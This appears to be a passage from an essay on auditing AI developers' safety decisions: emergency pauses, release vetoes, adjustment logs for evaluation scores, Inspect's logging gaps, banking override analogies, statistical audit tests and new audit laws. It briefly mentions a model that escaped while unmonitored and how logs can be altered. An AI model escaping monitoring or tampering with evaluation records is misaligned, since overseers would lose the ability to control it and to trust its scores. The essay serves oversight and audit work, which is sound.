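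Whether or not OpenAI formally used its fast track, it was right to act when it couldn't rule out the danger. Waiting for a firm finding would have left the model without the extra protection for another 25 days. OpenAI also tied the end of the pause to a security standard instead of a date, so nobody could get around the pause by waiting.

The later review is the weaker part because OpenAI made both the first assessment and the final one. A review by people who had no part in the original decision would be more reassuring.

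The 2025 framework allows the release of a model classified as Critical, the most severe level, if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. A release two days after that classification can therefore comply with the framework. But the decision then depends on someone's judgement of the safeguards, which a cap on changes to test scores doesn't limit.

The attack on Hugging Face in July shows a gap that a better committee procedure wouldn't have closed. According to Constantin, OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. An emergency procedure that starts only when people think a model is dangerous will fail when they wrongly think it is safe. Some triggers should therefore be automatic. For example, an alert from the monitoring system could stop a training run before anybody has decided how serious the alert is.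 Such alerts will sometimes be false, but a short interruption usually does little harm.

### Who should be able to stop a release

OpenAI's leaders were willing to pause in August, but an emergency procedure also has to work when they are unwilling. One critic of the 2023 framework objected that it treated decisions to halt and to proceed the same way, since leadership made both and the board could reverse either.

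The critic wanted the Preparedness team, the advisory group, leadership and the board to have a veto over risky releases and over further development past a checkpoint. In an emergency, each would also be able to halt work immediately, to allow time for proper consideration. The critic compared the situation to that of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but not veto it, while the people who decided were under political pressure.

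The objection is right that the framework's limits on release favoured caution. But leadership also had the final say on the scores those limits depended on, because changes to the scorecard went through the same decision process. OpenAI also described pausing as a last resort, which put some pressure on the advisory group to find an alternative.

A temporary emergency halt is much easier to defend than a permanent veto. If each of four bodies had a permanent veto, the most cautious one could block a model indefinitely, even if it was wrong. Suppose instead that each body could only halt a launch temporarily. If each would miss a real danger half the time and raise a false alarm at 5% of launches, and their mistakes were independent, all four would miss a real danger only about 6% of the time. At least one would raise a false alarm at about 19% of launches, so if each halt lasted seven days,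 false alarms would add an average delay of 1.3 days per launch.

In practice, the four bodies would read many of the same reports and make some of the same mistakes, so they would miss more dangers than this and probably raise fewer separate false alarms. People may also hesitate to use the power against the executives who appointed them. Protecting them from dismissal would help, and so would giving the power to at least one person outside the company.

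## Recording and auditing adjustments

Someone outside the company with the authority to stop a release needs to see how the committee arrived at its final score. An *adjustment log* lists each change to a score, who made it, the reason and evidence for it, and the score before and after. An auditor can use the log to check individual decisions and, once there are enough entries, to look for patterns.

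### What an outsider needs to reconstruct a decision

Someone unfamiliar with the case should be able to reproduce the score the company acted on by starting from the automated score and applying the log's entries in order. Suppose the model that scored 72 when it needed 75 gains three points because reviewers regrade 15 failures as safe, and the committee then adds two more. A log of only the committee's decision would show a two-point change and omit the three points that had already brought the model to the threshold.

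A full log of this case would hold at least:

| What to record | In the example |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, questions, grading program and formula | An exact identifier for each |
| Automated score, fixed before the committee meets | 72, from 360 safe responses out of 500 |
| Rules in force that day | Threshold of 75, five-point cap that includes regrading |
| Changes to single grades, and responses removed | 15 failures regraded as safe, none removed |
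| Score proposed and score allowed | 80 proposed, 77 allowed |
| Evidence | The 15 responses, and any human labels |
| People | Who proposed, approved and objected, and who had a stake in the launch |
| Times | Of the automated score, the proposal, the decision and the release |
| Later check | What finding would show that the change was wrong, and who will look for it |

The times of the human labels and the decision matter because a committee can write a convincing reason after it has decided. If the labels are dated two days after the decision, they can't have been the reason for it.

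The log also has to include scores that the committee reviewed and left unchanged, and proposals it rejected. Without these entries, an auditor who finds 20 changes can't tell whether the committee reviewed 25 scores or 500.

The log should also record changes to the rules, since lowering the threshold to 72 would have allowed the same model to be released. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers' commitments had weakened over time. They point out that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has sensibly revised a commitment or backed away from it.

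Some of the evidence will be too dangerous to publish, such as a response that explains how to make a weapon. The developer can give the full log to an auditor and publish a summary without the responses.

### What Inspect records

The Inspect software already handles the part of the log that covers single grades, since it keeps every earlier value when a reviewer edits a grade. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, it also stores a time, an author, a reason and a free field for anything else. The reason is optional, so a developer that wants one for every edit has to require it.

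Inspect also adds an event, visible in the log viewer, to the record of that response. The reviewer can attach a new explanation and notes. New notes replace the grader's, which may contain the grading model's reasoning, but the old notes remain in the history.

An edit changes only the copy in the computer's memory until the user saves it to a file, so a committee could see a corrected total on screen that is not in any saved log. The user can also postpone the automatic recalculation of the total while making many edits. An auditor should ask for the saved file and recalculate the total from the grades.

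Some changes leave a less complete record. A reviewer can mark a response as invalid, with the same details about who did it and why, but the function that reverses this doesn't take an author or a reason. When a user runs a set of evaluations, Inspect automatically retries logs that contain invalid responses. If reviewers invalidated 30 of the 140 failures and half of those requests got safe responses the second time, the score would rise by three points although nobody had changed a grade. UK AISI explains that overwriting the old grades with a new judge's grades removes the old ones from the file.

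The history isn't tamper-proof either. Users can enter any name as the author, and UK AISI warns people who open strangers' files that "whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". A developer can address this by giving an outsider a copy of the file as soon as the test ends, or a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal the contents.

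Inspect has no dedicated function for recording a committee's decision to raise the total from 75 to 77. The developer could record the decision in the log's general notes, where Inspect keeps an append-only history of changes with their authors and reasons. The developer would have to add its own fields for the proposal, the evidence and any objections.

Inspect is better at recording choices made earlier in the test. If somebody changes a setting during a run, such as the time limit, Inspect can store the new value along with who changed it, when and why. When several models grade each response by majority vote, it keeps the individual votes, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, so an auditor can see whether a verdict was unanimous.

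### How the FDIC explains its changes

US banks get advance notice of increases in their risk scores. The FDIC's (2011) guidelines give an example of the timetable. If the agency wants to raise a bank's score for April to June, it notifies the bank by about 15 June, with its reasons, the size of the increase and the date it takes effect. The bank has 60 days to respond. The FDIC considers the response along with any new data and sends its decision with the invoice in mid-September.

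A bank that wants a change must write to the FDIC within 35 days of the end of the quarter, with evidence of something the formula doesn't capture properly. If the FDIC refuses and the bank appeals, the FDIC's appeals committee publishes the appeal and its result.

The FDIC also publishes summaries of the requests. *Large and Highly Complex Bank Requests for Adjustments to Total Score* covers ten requests from January 2018 to June 2025. For each, it gives the date, the bank's argument and the reasons for the decision, but not the bank's name. The FDIC granted five of the ten.

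One bank had received a five-point reduction since 2017. On 11 June 2020 the FDIC gave notice that it would remove the reduction. The bank objected on 6 August, within the 60 days allowed, and again in December. The FDIC upheld its decision because the quality of the bank's assets had declined sharply. An outsider can follow the whole dispute without knowing which bank it was.

The summaries also allow some comparison between cases. In 2018, 2022 and 2025, banks argued that the formula overstated the risk of their interest-only mortgages. The FDIC granted only the 2022 request. It denied the other two because recalculating the score changed it by less than the five-point minimum. But the summaries omit the scores before and after recalculation, so outsiders can't check the result or tell how far each denied request fell short of the minimum.

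Another bank's five-point increase lasted from 2014 until 2020, when the FDIC agreed to the bank's request to remove it. The bank's position may have improved only shortly before then, but an objection from someone paying for an adjustment probably prompts a closer look than a routine quarterly review.

The FDIC gives its reasons for a reduction only on the invoice. An AI developer would instead need to give advance notice of changes that make its model look safer, because those changes may harm the public. It could notify a regulator or an outside evaluator early enough for them to respond before the release. Sixty days' notice would be hard to require in an industry that releases models this often, but a week might be enough to read one log.

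### Tests an auditor can run

The simplest statistic is the share of reviewed scores that the committee changed. A high share may mean the committee interferes too much or the test is poor, and the reasons in the log help distinguish the two.

Direction comes next. Suppose a committee has changed 20 scores, 17 of them in favour of release. If either direction were equally likely each time, there would be 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of 20 changes. Exactly 17 favour release in 1,140 of them, 18 in 190, 19 in 20, and all 20 in one. The probability of 17 or more is

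(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0013

or about one in 776. The auditor can be fairly confident that the committee leans towards release. Whether it is wrong to do so is a separate matter. Nearly all the mistakes by the judge in the speech audit were false alarms, so a perfect committee that corrected its scores would also raise nearly all of them. With one of the lenient judges from the Chinese benchmark, even ten changes in each direction could be far too generous.

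The calculation also assumes that the 20 decisions were independent. If the committee raised ten scores because of one fault in the grader, those ten changes are closer to a single decision. A committee that reviews only failing models will also naturally make lenient changes, since lowering a failing score doesn't change the result.

A committee can also favour release while raising and lowering equal numbers of scores. If it lowers ten scores by one point and raises ten by six, the average change is 2.5 points towards release. The test also often misses moderate leans. If a committee favours release in 70% of its changes, a sample of 20 changes would give a significant result at the usual 5% level only about 42% of the time.

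An auditor should look closely at scores near the decision threshold. Suppose the threshold is 75 and, before review, six models scored from 73 to just under 75 and five from 75 to just under 77. After review, the lower range holds one model and the upper range ten, because reviewers moved five models up across the threshold and none down. If crossings in either direction were equally likely, all five would go up one time in 32. The auditor must also compare the final scores with the automated ones, because final scores may cluster above 75 if developers keep training a model until it passes. In that case, the automated scores would cluster there too.

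The size of each change can be more informative than the cluster. If a model one point short of the threshold got one extra point and a model three points short got three, the changes were probably chosen to reach the threshold, since corrections of grading errors would be unlikely to match each model's gap.

If a developer has more than one panel, an auditor can compare them. Suppose two panels each review 40 scores, and one raises 12 while the other raises 24. If both applied the same standard to similar cases, a gap that large would occur about 1 time in 100. Assigning cases at random is the surest way to make them similar. Otherwise, a panel that handles only biology tests may change more scores because the biology grader is worse.

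An auditor who tries enough tests will find something suspicious in any log. With five independent tests that each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. The auditor should therefore choose the tests before opening the log, and treat a striking result as a reason to read the individual cases.

### Back-tests in banking and in AI

A *back-test* compares the automated and adjusted scores with what later turned out to be true. Banks have to do something like this when they use their own models to rate borrowers. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank must document when its staff may override what goes into a rating or what comes out of it, and who may approve this. It must record each override, and later analyse how the borrowers concerned performed, including separately for each person responsible. The international Basel standards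 likewise require banks to identify overrides and track their performance separately. (Bank rules use "override" for any departure from the model, including small adjustments.)

The EU rule covers inputs as well as outputs. A similar rule for AI evaluations would include regraded and removed responses in the same analysis as changes to the final score.

In 2011 guidance on bank models, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency wrote that frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, are often a sign that the model needs revision. This supports replacing an AI grader whose scores a committee repeatedly has to correct.

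Banks can learn from back-tests because they have many borrowers, some of whom default every year. Suppose a model puts 1,000 borrowers in a grade where 3% default each year, and staff move them to a grade where 1% do. About ten will default within a year if the staff are right and about 30 if the model is, so one year is enough to tell which.

An AI developer might release 20 models in five years. Suppose that each release has a 1% chance of leading to a serious incident if the committee does its job well, and a 2% chance if it is too lenient. The chance of getting through all 20 releases without an incident is then 82% with the good committee and 67% with the lenient one. A clean record therefore does little to show which kind of committee the developer has, even though the lenient one doubles the risk of each release.

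Back-tests work better on outcomes that occur often. After a model is released, an auditor could compare its adjusted score with the share of harmful responses in a sample of its real conversations. This would provide a result for every released model, though it wouldn't measure the chance of a catastrophe, and real users ask different questions from those in the test.

### Second panels and planted cases

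An auditor can check a committee's scores before real outcomes are known by having a second panel score the same cases without knowing the committee's decision, the name of the model or the threshold. Suppose that, across 20 cases, the committee's scores are three points safer on average than the panel's. If the differences have a standard deviation of five points, the margin of error is about 2.3 points either way, so the committee clearly leans towards release relative to the panel.

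The second panel should have no stake in the launch and should work from the original responses, not the first committee's summary. Inspect can calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. However, two panels that overlook the same problem can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

According to UK AISI, Inspect can attach outside human ratings to an existing log. By default, it calculates the result only from responses that have a human rating. If a panel rated only the easy responses, the average would be inflated, so the auditor should use the stricter setting, which stops with an error if any rating is missing.

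Planted cases go further because the auditor knows the true score. The auditor takes a test for which people have already labelled every response and prepares files for the committee. In some files, the automated score is correct but comes with a plausible complaint that the grader was too strict. In others, the grader was in fact too strict or too lenient. A good committee should leave the correct scores alone and adjust the wrong ones.

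Suppose the auditor plants ten correct scores just below the threshold, and the committee raises six of them. With so few cases, the committee's real rate of such mistakes could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Even 26% would be alarming, and the auditor would have this result within weeks.

The software fault in Allegheny County was an accidental test of this kind for the county's call workers.

A committee that handles only four releases a year would easily recognise a fake one. Planted items are easier to hide among the hundreds of individual responses that reviewers regrade. For whole releases, the developer could tell the committee in advance that some files will be exercises, though its members may then be more careful than usual. Neither method tests predictions, such as whether a login requirement will deter attackers.

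### Who could audit AI developers

Few outsiders now have a right to see an adjustment log. The strongest audit law so far is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). No earlier US law required this, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

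The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework must cover internal governance and outside evaluations, among other subjects (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

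A compliance audit mainly checks the general process. If a developer's framework lets its committee weigh all the evidence as it sees fit, a twenty-point change to a score complies. If the framework caps changes at five points and requires a log of them, the auditor has to examine individual changes. The law therefore makes a careful developer's commitments more binding, but this also gives every developer another reason to make few of them.

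On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws that MLex (2026) describes as a first step towards future audit requirements. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, and SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists that law as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law requires. The register affects who may do audits but doesn't give auditors access to developers' logs.

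In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, but this framework again concerns the general process. The code's safety chapter also requires a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. But if reviewers had changed 15 grades out of 500, five random samples would include one of those responses only about one time in seven. An official would also need the original grade to notice the change.

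Outside experts sometimes review a developer's own account of its risks. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and accepted the main conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. Reviewers can examine a particular score this way if the argument depends on it. They won't see a pattern across 20 changes unless the developer also gives them the log, including the cases that no report included.

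Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, are the most likely to see individual changes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged to match this at OpenAI. An evaluator present when the committee meets could record the automated score beforehand, read the responses and ask why the committee changed the score. Because the pledges are voluntary, the companies set the terms, including whether evaluators see the log at all. The terms also need to cover publication. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an auditor who finds that 17 out of 20 changes were lenient should be able to report this without the company's consent.
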